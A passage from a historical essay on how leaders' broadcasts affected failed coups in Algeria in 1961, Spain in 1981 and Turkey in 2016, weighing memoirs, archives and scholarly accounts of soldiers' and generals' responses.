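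Horne, as Mitsuishi summarizes him, thought the order also gave wavering commanders a perfect excuse to side with the government. The officers in the example of the ten commanders had much the same excuse.

Soldiers who do nothing won't stop the kind of coup that Edward Luttwak describes, and the four generals needed little more than an inactive army to seize Algiers. But once the plot in Paris had failed, they needed pilots to fly paratroopers across the Mediterranean, signallers to pass messages between rebel units, and drivers and clerks to keep half a million men supplied in the middle of a war. An unwilling soldier in any of these jobs could hurt the coup by not doing it.

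Debré broadcast a very different appeal about three hours after de Gaulle. He warned that troops might arrive by air from Algeria and said he was closing the airports around Paris. He told civilians that if the sirens sounded, they should go at once to the airfields, on foot or by car, and persuade the soldiers that they were mistaken. People who obeyed would have had to leave home at night and face paratroopers unarmed. A few dozen would have achieved little, so each person had reason to wonder how many others would go. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, hundreds went to the airfields and prepared vehicles to block the runways. The paratroopers never came, so nobody learned whether persuasion would have worked.

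Debré may also have weakened de Gaulle's message. De Gaulle had just described the generals as an isolated handful, but his prime minister made them sound capable of capturing Paris. An undecided officer who heard both men could reasonably have concluded that the government had no troops to defend itself. The anarchist editorialist thought de Gaulle was probably the only member of the government who had kept his head. Ministers did fear a landing, though, and cars on a runway could stop an aircraft whether or not the broadcast changed anyone's loyalties.

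### How the speech reached the barracks

The plotters had taken over the radio stations and newspapers in Algeria and cut its links with the outside world. In a report written a few days later and reproduced in the Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (2007), the Swiss consul in Algiers said he had been unable to reach his government by telephone, telegraph or post, but could still hear radio from mainland France. Early on Saturday he found Radio-Alger off the air and learned from a mainland station that the plotters were taking control of the city. On Tuesday night he followed the end of the coup on mainland stations.

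The government had more trouble hearing from Algeria. In *Alger ne répond plus !*, Mouillé (2016) recalls serving as a captain in the gendarmerie, a military police force, in the eastern city of Constantine. He and his colonel had expected a revolt, so they had hidden powerful radio sets in the attics of a barracks ten kilometres away. During the coup he asked gendarmes around the region which regiments had joined it and sent the results to Paris. Mouillé says this was the government's only reliable link with Algeria, though he is not a neutral judge of its importance.

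Portable transistor radios, then fairly new, let conscripts listen to broadcasts from France. According to Brazzoduro, the first portable transistor set went on sale in France in 1956, and sales boomed in 1959 and 1960. Older radios used valves, which made them heavy, fragile and slow to warm up. A transistor set was small and could run for up to six months on ordinary torch batteries, so soldiers could use one in a remote post. There were models for every budget, and the army's newspaper for the troops carried special offers.

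Sergeants, who earned more, tended to buy their own radios and listen alone, while privates often pooled their money for one and left it on in the kitchen or a common room. The privates listened for news, but above all for when their own class of conscripts would go home. This habit must have helped de Gaulle, because anything he decided about Algeria could affect that date. Listening together also made the speech nearly common knowledge within a barracks.

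The army's psychological warfare office ran a Radio-Alger programme for soldiers, but most conscripts preferred commercial stations that transmitted from outside France, such as Europe no. 1 in the Saar and Radio Monte-Carlo in Monaco. The plotters controlled neither station. Radio Monte-Carlo repeated the speech every hour, so a soldier on guard at eight could hear it at nine or ten. People in Algeria also copied the speech onto leaflets.

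Mitsuishi, again following Horne, names Radio-Alger itself as a second relay. On this account, the plotters had captured the station but hadn't thought to cut off the signal from France, even though they had killed a man to take another transmitter.

Mitsuishi also thinks that de Gaulle prepared for this by having several thousand transistor radios issued to the troops some weeks earlier, supposedly for entertainment. The story comes from Frederick Forsyth's thriller *The Day of the Jackal*, and the only other support Mitsuishi cites is a photograph in Horne's book. Mitsuishi estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 sets would have meant one for every 50 to 100 men. The story may be true, but conscripts had been buying their own radios and could have heard the speech without the issued ones.

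### What the soldiers did

The loss of aircraft hurt the generals most. The rebels had started with 45 large Noratlas transports and two regiments of other transport planes. On Monday morning Challe learned that so many had left for France that he could no longer invade the mainland. By Tuesday every transport had gone, according to Mitsuishi, including a flying field hospital. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives a lower figure of more than half of the transports and fighters. Some pilots who stayed pretended their engines were faulty.

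Two parachute regiments that Challe was counting on to take over the Oran region refused to advance, and the police in Algiers returned to the government's side on Tuesday evening. That night the Swiss consul watched from his hotel balcony as the gendarmerie's armoured vehicles replaced the paratroopers'. Conscript units were also moving in on the city centre. The plotters' radio called their supporters to the main square, where the generals appeared but couldn't address the crowd because they had no working microphone. An essay in Small Wars Journal remarks on the sheepish smiles the generals had given the cameras, which can't have reassured the soldiers risking their careers for them. Challe gave himself up on Wednesday, and the other three went into hiding.

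De Gaulle had broadcast again on Tuesday evening, ordering loyal troops to fire on the rebels, but none did. When the two sides came close to a clash, the loyal troops often withdrew. They had little reason to shoot because the coup was already collapsing. Even so, soldiers who had obeyed an earlier order not to help the plotters ignored this one, which fits Singh's view that officers want above all to avoid a civil war.

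Smaller acts of resistance are harder to check. The Global Nonviolent Action Database describes conscripts staying in their barracks, soldiers losing orders on purpose and slowing communications, regiments setting up committees to replace their commanders, and civil servants hiding files. Its sources are an article and two books, one of them by Gene Sharp, a leading advocate of nonviolent resistance. Mitsuishi gives a very similar list but takes it from another of Sharp's books, which Mitsuishi translated into Japanese, so the agreement between the two accounts adds little evidence. Horne's history gives some different examples. Signals units refused to pass on the rebels' messages, someone threw a grenade into the command post of a rebel regiment, and slogans on barracks walls warned officers not to count on the men.

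*Je vous le raconte volontiers, parce qu'on ne me l'a jamais demandé* (Roche, 1992) draws on interviews from 1987 to 1991, in which two former conscripts gave precise examples of resistance. One said that when rebel legionnaires came to recruit at his base at Télergma, the officers had arranged for the whole regiment to be away on manoeuvres. The other was at Sétif, where the local general was hesitating. A conscript lieutenant passed round a petition of loyalty to the government, which every conscript signed, and the garrison refused to supply fuel to a company of the First Foreign Parachute Regiment.

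A third man had been on a ship bringing discharged conscripts home to Marseille. The authorities kept it offshore, apparently because they feared that the men supported the generals. The captain had to warn the authorities of a riot on board.

Roche warns that these memories may have absorbed later accounts. Ten of twelve French school textbooks described the conscripts' resistance to the putsch, and the witnesses' children would have read them. In an earlier project on the Second World War, no woman mentioned painting imitation stockings on her legs until a film showing this returned to television. Three women then remembered it. The stories from Télergma and Sétif are specific enough to be plausible, but Roche's retellings include neither a radio nor de Gaulle's speech, and at Télergma it was the officers who organized the resistance.

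Mouillé's memoir does mention radios. Even in the mountains, he writes, soldiers were listening to their transistors and resented being stuck in Algeria, and he counts this among the reasons the generals failed. From the reports he collected, he concluded that the Foreign Legion and the paratroopers were all in revolt, while in other units the officers were divided and the men were openly hostile to the coup. He too wrote long afterwards, though collecting such reports had been his job at the time. In his account, the conscripts seem moved less by de Gaulle's authority than by the wish to go home.

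### Was it a "victory of the transistors"?

Louis Terrenoire, de Gaulle's minister of information, called the outcome a "victory of the transistors". He was responsible for state broadcasting, so he was also praising his own department. Brazzoduro finds the phrase excessive but thinks it captures both the danger to the republic and the novelty of the portable radio. The obvious test of Terrenoire's claim is how the coup was doing before the address at eight on Sunday evening.

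| Commander or force | Position before de Gaulle spoke |
|---|---|
| Oran | The commander refused Challe's demand to join |
| Constantine | General Michel Gouraud wavered, while his staff sided with the plotters |
| Tizi-Ouzou, in Kabylia | General Simon fled by night to the loyal gendarmes in Constantine |
| Navy | It stayed neutral from Saturday |
| Gendarmerie in Algiers and Oran | Its commanders waited to see which side would win |

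Accounts differ on what happened in Constantine. Some say that the commander there, Gouraud, refused to join, like his colleague in Oran. Mouillé, who was in the city, found on Saturday morning that the army's entire headquarters had gone over to the rebels. Gouraud certainly took part at some point, because a court later gave him seven years in prison. But Challe discovered on Monday that Constantine had never fully supported him. General Philippe Ginestet, in the south of the Oran region, stayed loyal, as did his troops, including some from the Foreign Legion. It isn't clear whether he decided before or after the speech.

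When Challe counted his forces on Sunday morning, he found that he could fully rely only on the units in and around Algiers. Salan arrived from Madrid around midday. The former Spanish minister who saw him off had told him that the cause was lost. The Swiss consul heard similar opinions over the weekend. His Belgian colleague told him of a general who had met Challe and Jouhaud and was amazed at how little they had planned. Challe and Jouhaud's only hope seemed to be that the revolt would spread, and the news from Oran and Constantine was not promising.

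Mitsuishi repeats Werth's judgement that 23 April was the great turning point, but Mitsuishi's own chronology casts some doubt on it. The plot in Paris collapsed on Saturday, the navy had already declined to choose a side, and Challe's bad count came about ten hours before the speech. Some of the pilots may also have left before de Gaulle spoke, since Challe learned of their departure early the next day.

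The historian Maurice Vaïsse, who was born in Algeria and was living there in 1961, gives de Gaulle a large share of the credit for the putsch's failure. Vaïsse (2011), *Comment de Gaulle fit échouer le putsch d'Alger* ("How de Gaulle made the Algiers putsch fail"), uses declassified archives to explain how he stopped the generals. Vaïsse (2021), *Le putsch d'Alger*, pays more attention to the army, whose officers had been through repeated crises since 1940 that blurred the line between military duty and politics. Vaïsse sees something almost tragic in the conflict of duties and loyalties that the generals faced in April 1961. On this account, many of them were weighing these duties as well as guessing who would win. An officer might have sworn to his men that France would stay in Algeria and still think it his duty to obey the president.

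The speech mattered more to officers than Terrenoire's phrase suggests, because de Gaulle told them publicly which duty came first. That also counts somewhat against Singh's view that officers mostly back the likely winner, though duty and the wish to be on the winning side probably both played a part. Mouillé writes scornfully of the gendarmerie commanders in Algiers and Oran, who sent Paris no information and waited to see which side would win.

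The coup would probably have failed without the speech, but more slowly. On Monday the deputy governor of the Bank of Algeria told the Swiss consul that Algeria had no refinery and would soon run out of petrol, and that supplies of medicine and milk were also at risk. If France kept up a strict blockade, the situation would be disastrous within days. About ten million workers in France held a one-hour general strike that afternoon, but they could not directly obstruct the coup in Algeria.

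A slower failure could have been much bloodier, as rebel and loyal units would have had more time to clash. France also had a nuclear device at its test site in the Sahara. Technicians exploded it on Tuesday morning, apparently ahead of schedule, to keep it out of the generals' hands.

De Gaulle's speech can best explain why the waverers and conscripts moved so quickly, and here transistor radios did matter. If a base had had only heavy valve sets, an officer who sympathized with Challe could have switched them off and told his men whatever he liked. He could hardly do that when every kitchen had a radio and Radio Monte-Carlo was repeating the president's order every hour.

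## Spain, 1981: orders to the generals, then a message on television

King Juan Carlos of Spain began with the officers, whereas de Gaulle, twenty years earlier, had appealed directly to their soldiers. On the night of 23 February 1981 the king spent hours telephoning generals, sent them a written order, and then announced it on television at about 1:15 the next morning. Because the private messages came first, the Spanish case gives some idea of what a public message can add.

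### A coup in the king's name

Spain had been a democracy for less than four years. General Francisco Franco had ruled as dictator until 1975 and had chosen Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state. By early 1981 the governing party was breaking up and inflation was about 15 percent. The Basque separatists of ETA and a smaller armed group had killed 98 people in 1980, targeting mainly soldiers and police. The prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, resigned at the end of January.

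In *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, the historian Roberto Muñoz Bolaños reconstructs the plot largely from the trial records. General Alfonso Armada, the army's deputy chief of staff, led it. He had been the king's tutor and then his secretary. Armada wanted to head a coalition government that would include socialists and communists but not regional nationalists. Parliament was about to elect someone else, so the plotters planned to create an emergency that Armada could offer to resolve.

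Under the plan, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, would seize the Congress of Deputies. Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch was one of eleven *captains general*, who each commanded a military region. He would occupy Valencia and the surrounding region and persuade the other captains general to follow his example. The Brunete armoured division would occupy Madrid. Armada would go to the king's palace, the Zarzuela, and then to the Congress, where the captive deputies would vote him into office.

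The plan depended on soldiers believing that the king wanted it. In Muñoz Bolaños's account, Armada told Milans that the king supported the operation. Milans passed this on to the leaders of several other military plots, who then put their own plans aside.

Article 62 of the Spanish constitution gives the king supreme command of the armed forces. The constitutional lawyer Enrique Belda Pérez-Pedrero (2012), in *23 de febrero de 1981*, considers this command purely symbolic, since the armed forces answer to the government, but accepts that most officers at the time took the words literally. On the night of the coup attempt, most of the captains general spoke of obeying the king rather than the government. Even officers who disliked democracy had a reason to obey him. Nearly all the captains general had joined Franco's rising in 1936, and some officers respected the Crown because Franco had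 asked them to in his political testament.

In Algiers, André Zeller had claimed that the army was already in control, and nobody could refute him without knowing what dozens of regiments were doing. The Spanish plotters mainly claimed that the king, as supreme commander, had approved, which he could refute by himself over the telephone. They could hardly lock up a man they said they were serving, so he was free to make the calls.

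### The evening of 23 February

At 18:22 Tejero led his civil guards into the chamber, where the deputies were voting on Suárez's successor with the whole cabinet present. Belda Pérez-Pedrero counts more than a hundred guards, while *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) gives 200. The king heard the attack on the radio.

Other listeners heard it too, because some radio stations were covering the session live. According to *Delivering a Coup D'état* (Darias and Rodríguez Ortega, 2021), the state broadcaster, Radiotelevisión Española (RTVE), then had a television monopoly but was only recording the session. Three of its four cameras soon shut off, but the fourth ran unnoticed for over half an hour. On the recording, a captain tells the deputies to wait for "the competent military authority", who should arrive within about half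 an hour to decide what to do.

Armada had told Tejero to avoid violence, but the guards fired shots in the chamber and tried to knock down the deputy prime minister, who was a general. Muñoz Bolaños thinks this violence disrupted the whole plan. On his secretary's advice and with the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the king decided to keep troops off the streets, whatever it took.

That secretary, General Sabino Fernández Campo, later gave the investigators an account of the night, which appeared in Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981). He had strong reasons to protect the king, but he was present for much of what he describes. The king was in sports clothes when the news came, because he had planned to play squash.

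One of Fernández Campo's first calls was to General Juste, who commanded the Brunete division. Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace, then whether he was expected there. Fernández Campo answered no to both. "Ah, that changes the situation," Juste replied. Someone had evidently led him to think that Armada would be at the king's side. At about seven Armada telephoned and offered to come and explain events to the king. Fernández Campo had told the king about Juste's questions, so the king told Armada to stay where he was.

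Also at seven, Milans declared a state of emergency in his region without legal authority. He based his decree on one that a rebel general had issued in Navarre in July 1936. Military vehicles drove through Valencia, soldiers entered local media offices, and the state radio's Valencia station broadcast his announcement.

At a quarter to eight, a captain arrived with soldiers and armoured vehicles at RTVE's headquarters outside Madrid. According to *Dispositivos militares «tomaron» para su protección los edificios de Rtve*, a press report from that night, he first told the television director to carry on as normal, then went to the director general's office and ordered the radio to play only military music and the television to drop its news programmes. The soldiers threatened several times to shoot. The report also gives a less alarming account, in which they had come to protect the buildings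 under an emergency plan, but this doesn't explain the ban on news.

The plotters held the national broadcaster for about an hour and a half and announced nothing. By Naunihal Singh's standard this was a large waste, since a broadcast from Madrid was their best chance of convincing the other regions that the coup had succeeded. The silence may have been partly deliberate, because Armada meant to appear later as the deputies' rescuer and couldn't easily do that if the plotters had already proclaimed him on the radio.

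The king's staff discovered the occupation of RTVE by accident, after its director general, Fernando Castedo, sounded odd on the telephone. The head of the royal household called the colonel whose unit was there, and the colonel promised to withdraw his men. They left between 9:00 and 9:15.

Meanwhile, the king was telephoning the captains general. At about eight he told Antonio Elícegui in Zaragoza that somebody was using his name falsely and that he had authorized nothing. He told Elícegui to take orders only from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and to check with him if he doubted any order. At about the same time the king reached Milans, who said he was at the king's orders and had only taken measures to keep the peace, and asked him to speak to Armada. Fernández Campo telephoned Tejero, who said that he obeyed only Milans. When Fernández Campo asked why he had invoked the king's name, Tejero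 hung up.

Armada tried again at about nine. He told the king, and then Fernández Campo, that other regions might follow Valencia and that the Congress could end in a massacre. He offered to go there and, if necessary, to become prime minister. Fernández Campo replied, on the king's instructions, that anything Armada did would be on his own behalf and that he must not use the king's name.

The written order to the captains general went out at 22:35, according to an unsigned chronology declassified in 2026 and described in Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026).

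### After midnight

At half past midnight the palace told Juste that the king's message would be on television as soon as possible. Juste urged them to hurry. He said a military police unit was no longer under his control and Major Pardo Zancada was leading it to join Tejero.

At a quarter to one, Armada entered the Congress building and showed Tejero his list of ministers. Tejero had expected a military government. He called the proposal a botched job and refused to let Armada address the deputies, even when Armada hinted that the king would confirm it by telephone.

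An RTVE executive, Pedro Erquicia, was responsible for recording the king, who sat at his desk in the palace in the uniform of the army's highest rank. Fernández Campo put the broadcast at 01:12. ABC's *Mensaje del Rey a los españoles* (1981), published later the same day, gives 01:14, which is probably more accurate because it dates from that night. By then, almost seven hours had passed since Tejero entered the chamber, and four since the soldiers left RTVE.

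According to Fernández Campo, the king sent Milans a personal order eight minutes after the broadcast to withdraw every unit he had moved and to tell Tejero to give up. The king wrote that no coup could claim his backing, because any coup would be against him. He swore that he would neither abdicate nor leave Spain, and said that anyone who rebelled would be responsible for a civil war.

Milans still did not back down. At about four the king told him that "this must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026). Sources give different times for his retreat. Elícegui testified that he heard at half past four that Milans had withdrawn his troops and was about to cancel the decree. Belda Pérez-Pedrero puts the withdrawal at about five, and Catalan News puts Milans's public statement at six. All three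 times could be right if the troops withdrew before the announcement.

Tejero surrendered at midday, after negotiators promised in writing not to punish the lower ranks. A general signed the promise on the bonnet of a parked car.

### What the king said, and whom it reached

In a very short televised message, the king asked Spaniards for calm and confidence and read out an order he had sent to the captains general and their naval and air force counterparts. In the order, he confirmed, to avoid "any possible confusion", that he had instructed the civil authorities and the Joint Chiefs to take all necessary measures to keep constitutional order. Any military measure would need the Joint Chiefs' approval. He ended the message by saying that the Crown could not tolerate attempts to interrupt by force the democratic process that the people had approved in a referendum.

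De Gaulle had mocked his opponents and asked the French to help him. Juan Carlos did not name or threaten anyone, ask the public to do anything, or mention that the plotters had been using his name. The line about the Joint Chiefs was probably the most useful one for soldiers, because it let them judge an order by whether the Joint Chiefs had approved it. Milans had no such approval for his decree, and neither did any colonel who told his men to drive into Madrid. As in Algeria, a soldier could comply by staying in barracks.

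The captains general learned little from the broadcast, because the written order showed that it was addressed to all of them and the king had already spoken to most of them. The broadcast made more difference to lower-ranking officers. A captain general who received a private order could keep it to himself or distort it. Elícegui did something like this after his call from the king, when he demanded that the civil governor of Zaragoza come to army headquarters and said that the king had ordered it, which was untrue. Once the order was on television, every major could compare it with what his general told him.

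Juste's reaction at half past midnight is the best evidence that a commander felt the need for this. He had changed his mind after learning in the early evening that Armada was not at the palace, but his knowing this had not stopped one of his own units from leaving without permission shortly before half past midnight.

The televised message also committed the king to opposing the coup. Armada had spent months hinting that the king was secretly on his side, and an officer who believed this could dismiss a telephone call as a denial made for appearances. Milans may well have been thinking this way when he told the king to speak to Armada. It was much harder to believe that a king who secretly wanted the coup would denounce it in front of the whole country. Juan Carlos seems to have understood this, since he wrote to Milans that "after this message I can no longer turn back". People who suspect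 him may reply that this implies he could have turned back before the message.

Civilians had also been waiting for news. Juan Carlos later told a biographer that members of the trade union Comisiones Obreras had rung him several times before the broadcast to say they were burning their files and taking to the hills. He told them not to, saying he had things under control, but he could reassure only a few people by phone.

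The broadcast did not end the coup immediately, however. Pardo Zancada joined Tejero in the Congress and stayed there until midday, more than ten hours after the king had spoken. Milans held out for at least three hours and received two more private messages from the king in that time. Fernández Campo says the king decided to go on television once he knew where the captains general stood. If that is right, the king spoke when the odds were already in his favour, so the coup's later collapse doesn't show how much the speech contributed.

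### Eleven generals watching one another

Muñoz Bolaños argues that the coup failed because the senior generals were divided. Several wanted to support Milans but held back because they feared fighting their own colleagues, as in 1936. He rejects the usual story, in which the king gave orders and every general except Milans obeyed.

His best evidence is a handwritten list by Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general in Madrid, who noted that evening where each of his colleagues stood.

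| Region | Captain general | Quintana Lacaci's view of him |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (Madrid) | Quintana Lacaci | Loyal to the king |
| 2nd | Merry Gordon | Waiting for the others so that he can join |
| 3rd (Valencia) | Milans del Bosch | In revolt |
| 4th (Barcelona) | Pascual Galmés | Law-abiding at heart, but will join if the 5th does |
| 5th (Zaragoza) | Elícegui | Keeps ringing to ask what Quintana Lacaci will do |
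| 6th | Polanco | Completely loyal |
| 7th | Campano | Many doubts, wants to do more than go on alert |
| 8th | Fernández Posse | Law-abiding at heart, but will join if the 6th does |
| 9th | Delgado | Completely loyal |
| Balearic Islands | De la Torre | Waiting, would join Milans |
| Canary Islands | González del Yerro | Doubtful, then loyal once he learned of Milans's and Armada's roles |

This is only Quintana Lacaci's impression, formed in a hurry, and he may have been unfair to González del Yerro, the general in the Canaries. Both Milans and Fernández Campo said that González del Yerro had condemned the coup early on. Still, the account illustrates a coordination game well. Only three of the eleven commanders were firmly loyal and only one was in revolt. Most of the others were undecided, and Quintana Lacaci describes several of them by saying whom they would follow.

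According to these notes, much depended on Elícegui in Zaragoza. If he had joined Milans, Pascual Galmés would have followed. Merry Gordon was waiting for others to move, De la Torre already leaned towards Milans, and Campano might well have joined too. That would have put six of the eleven regions on the plotters' side.

Elícegui was sympathetic to the coup. A former subordinate recalled him telling his commanders in October 1980 that the army might soon have to step forward again, and he had met Milans in Madrid two weeks before the coup. He also had the means to act, because part of the Brunete division was on exercises near Zaragoza with more than a hundred tanks. Its officers came to his headquarters that evening and pressed for troops on the streets. The civil governor, whom Elícegui had summoned, later said that they had almost hit him.

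At about nine Elícegui received an order to confine all troops to barracks. Five minutes later, units of the Brunete division left their barracks. Pascual Galmés rang from Barcelona, and Elícegui assured him that the unit had no ammunition and nothing was happening. The governor asked the regional air force commander to stop the column, but the commander asked only to be kept informed. At about half past nine, the units turned back. Muñoz Bolaños is not sure why, but it may have been because no other region except Valencia had sent out troops, or because Armada's plan was going ahead again at that hour.

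Armada recalled many years later that Elícegui had said he was doing nothing, but that leaving Milans on his own seemed a rotten thing to do. Armada, a convicted plotter, had some interest in sharing the blame. But the remark fits Elícegui's behavior, since he sympathized with the coup and waited.

Events in Zaragoza suggest that the king's word did not settle everything. At eight he personally told Elícegui to obey the Joint Chiefs, but troops came out an hour later. This is weaker evidence that the king didn't matter. The generals divided partly over him, and Quintana Lacaci said he stayed within the law out of loyalty to the king. The waverers held back because men like Quintana Lacaci would not join. So the king may have needed to convince only a few generals, as long as the rest could see that they were convinced.

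The army's divisions also predated the coup. When Suárez legalized the Communist Party in 1977, the army's leaders were furious but too divided to act together. If the army had been united in 1981, the king might have made the same calls and failed.

### Other institutions, and the plotters' own mistakes

The next day, El País' *Con la Constitución* (1981) described the king as the most resolute defender of the constitution. Belda Pérez-Pedrero thinks the press, and later many lawyers, gave the king too much of the credit. With the ministers captive, their deputies formed a temporary government under Francisco Laína, the director of state security. The Joint Chiefs kept the chain of command working, and commanders issued counter-orders to the Brunete division and the parachute brigade. Belda Pérez-Pedrero thinks the king acted together with these bodies and mostly repeated orders they had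 already given.

Belda Pérez-Pedrero reads the televised message in the same way, as suggesting that the government issued the order and the king transmitted it. In the message, the king said that he had passed on an order, and he made the Joint Chiefs responsible for approving military action. The Supreme Court's judgment of April 1983 gives this reading some support. The court convicted the plotters partly for disobeying the king, but noted that the Senate, Laína's committee and the military leadership had been acting alongside him.

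Part of this argument is about what the constitution should mean. Belda Pérez-Pedrero doesn't want one night in 1981 to give future kings emergency powers, and he worries about a democracy depending on a single hereditary official. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us whom the soldiers listened to. He also says that Laína repeatedly ordered the plotters to stop and that they ignored him. If the king was only repeating the government's orders, they had an authority coming from him that they lacked coming from the government.

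His doubt about Milans is more serious. He says nobody has proved that Milans withdrew because of the king's orders rather than because the coup had failed. By half past four, no other region had joined, the Brunete division had not taken Madrid, and Armada had come back from the Congress with nothing. Milans could have retreated for these reasons alone. But he knew most of this by two in the morning and still kept his troops out. He gave way soon after the king rang at four, so the call probably had some effect, if only on the timing.

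The plotters also undermined themselves. About half an hour before the king appeared on television, Tejero stopped Armada from asking the deputies to elect him, though they might never have agreed. Armada had never told Tejero what the coup was for. Belda Pérez-Pedrero thinks the coup's success depended on the king either proposing Armada or endorsing the result, so it may have been lost by seven in the evening, when Juan Carlos refused to let Armada come to the palace.

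### The documents released in 2026

On 25 February 2026, two days after the coup's 45th anniversary, the Spanish government published 153 documents about it. Tejero died the same day, aged 93. Ministers argued in the declassification order, printed in the official gazette as *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero* (BOE, 2026), that the papers no longer posed any risk to national security. They noted that Germany had already released a record of its ambassador's conversation with the king about the coup, and said Spaniards shouldn't have to rely on other countries for their own history.

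It isn't clear how complete the release is. A government spokesperson said in La Moncloa's *Council of Ministers* (2026) that it covered "all the information found to date". Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono report that it contains about a quarter of the documentation located so far. There are no audio recordings, and the full court file remains closed.

Much of the content was already known. In August 1981, for example, Diario 16 had published the king's warning to Milans that a coup would be against him. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) concludes that the papers favour the king. One of them is an unsigned text, apparently by plotters, about what went wrong. They wrote that their first mistake was "having left the Bourbon free and treating him as if he were a gentleman". Some of them had wanted to kill him if he refused to join.

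The regret is good evidence that the plotters thought the king had beaten them, but it doesn't show that capturing him would have worked. Armada needed the king's blessing, and generals who were ready to obey the king would hardly have joined the men who had locked him up.

Other papers are less flattering to the king. In February 1982, shortly before the trial, the intelligence service reported claims that he had secretly met Milans and other leading plotters, supposedly to keep the trial from damaging the Crown. According to Ara's *The 23-F documents reveal suspicions of "confidential interviews"*, the agents' sources were small, well-placed circles in Cantabria and Madrid. Even if the meetings took place, they would not show that the king had approved the coup, only that he was worried about what the defendants might say. At least six of the intelligence service's own officers had known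 of the plot or helped it.

Police also recorded Tejero's wife and daughter on the telephone that day. The two women complained that everyone had now abandoned Tejero, who had told his family that the king and all the captains general were behind him. He seems to have believed this, but he had heard it from Armada and Milans, so his belief is not independent evidence that the king supported the coup.

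Muñoz Bolaños, citing his own earlier book, alleges that the Joint Chiefs drafted a decree taking power themselves, and that the king favoured it until Fernández Campo explained that it would make the armed forces look like the masters of the country. If this is true, the king was less sure of himself in the first hours than he appeared on television. With every minister a hostage, though, he might have seen the decree as a way to fill the gap in government rather than as a coup.

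Accounts of Armada's visit to the Congress also differ. The court found that the army chief of staff, José Gabeiras, had authorized it. In his memoirs, the king says he refused permission outright, whereas Fernández Campo testified only that Armada was not to go in the king's name.

The largest gap is the king's calls to the eleven captains general, for which the release includes no transcript. He says in his memoirs that about half of the generals favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. Quintana Lacaci's list makes it believable that about half favoured joining. The claim that they would not go against the king rests mainly on his own word, and Elícegui's conduct in Zaragoza suggests that at least one of them came close to doing so.

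## Turkey, 2016: a video call relayed by private television

In July 2016 Turkish soldiers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan while he was on holiday in Marmaris, on the south-western coast. Erdoğan spoke mainly to civilians and asked them to go out and face the army, whereas de Gaulle and Juan Carlos had told soldiers what they must not do.

The army had removed Turkish governments before. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, count four successful interventions between 1960 and 1997 and two failed ones. Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) had been winning elections since 2002 while growing more authoritarian. It had brought the army under its control with help from the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. According to *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey*, police and prosecutors linked to Gülen used fabricated digital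 evidence to imprison top generals and hundreds of other officers, which opened their posts to his followers. The AKP and Gülen's followers then fell out. By July 2016 the government was reportedly a few weeks away from purging his supporters from the armed forces.

### The night of 15 July

Much of what we know about the timing comes from the leaked messages of a WhatsApp group used by some of the plotters in Istanbul. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (@trbrtc and @hasavrat, 2016) gives the messages in Turkish and English, and the investigative group Bellingcat checked them against photographs, tweets and news reports. The messages after 22:45 have almost no timestamps and are partly out of order, so when they were sent is sometimes a guess. The transcript covers only Istanbul and nearby Sakarya.

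A major set up the plotters' WhatsApp group at 21:15 on a Friday evening. By 21:45 soldiers were stopping traffic on the two bridges over the Bosphorus, and at about 22:00 fighter jets were flying over Ankara. Soon afterwards the plotters reported that most of the Istanbul police chief's deputies were obeying them, and a colonel asked the group to tell their friends in the police that he kissed their eyes, a Turkish expression of affection.

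In the first official response, Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım spoke by telephone on a news channel and called the operation an insurrection. *The Role that the Media Played*, a commentary in a journal close to the government, puts the call at 22:20, but Bellingcat's time of 23:01 is more likely, since Esen and Gumuscu also put it at about eleven. The commander of the Second Army then said publicly that the plotters had broken the chain of command.

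At 00:05 soldiers at the state broadcaster, TRT, forced the presenter Tijen Karaş at gunpoint to read a declaration that the "Peace at Home Council" had taken over the country to restore democracy and the rule of law. The plotters were "making a fact", as Naunihal Singh recommends, but the declaration came more than two hours after they blocked the bridges and an hour after the prime minister had contradicted them. It also named no leader, so no general was visibly staking his life on the outcome.

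Erdoğan appeared on the private channel CNN Türk at around 00:26. At 01:06 a newspaper published a statement by General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army, whose units the plotters were using in Istanbul. He called the plotters a small faction and told people not to worry.

The violence then got worse. Aircraft bombed the parliament, and at 01:43 a major at the Bosphorus bridges reported that his men had shot 20 to 30 people. At 03:21 soldiers forced CNN Türk off the air. By then Erdoğan had left Marmaris. He reached Istanbul's Atatürk Airport during the night and held a press conference there. Pictures of soldiers surrendering to civilians appeared at 04:41, and the soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge surrendered about two hours later.

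### From a phone to the minarets

Erdoğan first made a statement that evening to reporters outside his hotel, but the satellite link failed and nobody broadcast it. So he made a FaceTime video call to Hande Fırat, who ran CNN Türk's Ankara office, and she held her phone up to a studio camera. In AFP's *Mr President?* (2016), Fırat recalls that her hand was trembling and that she worried about losing the connection and about whether his face filled the screen.

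The plotters had several chances to stop this message, and the best was to capture Erdoğan. The sociologist Kieran Healy pointed out the next day that a captive leader cannot give an interview. Commandos raided Erdoğan's hotel, but he had already left. The University of Birmingham's *How Turkey's President used social media to save himself* reports that he escaped by less than half an hour, but it also places his call more than an hour too late, so its timings are unreliable.

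The plotters could also have cut his connection, but they made no serious attempt to shut down the internet. One of their units did try to seize a telecommunications centre in Istanbul, and shot a local official who stood in the way. *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey* contrasts the plotters with the Thai army, which took great trouble to control social media during its 2014 coup and succeeded without killing anyone.

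Fırat's channel could have refused the call. It belonged to the Doğan group, which the government had often attacked, and the plotters had ordered every channel to carry their declaration. Esen and Gumuscu think that airing the call hurt the plotters badly, because CNN Türk was watched by secular opponents of Erdoğan who might otherwise have supported the coup. Viewers also had more reason to trust a channel that did not favor him, and on Edmond's model, an independent station of this kind could hurt plotters a good deal.

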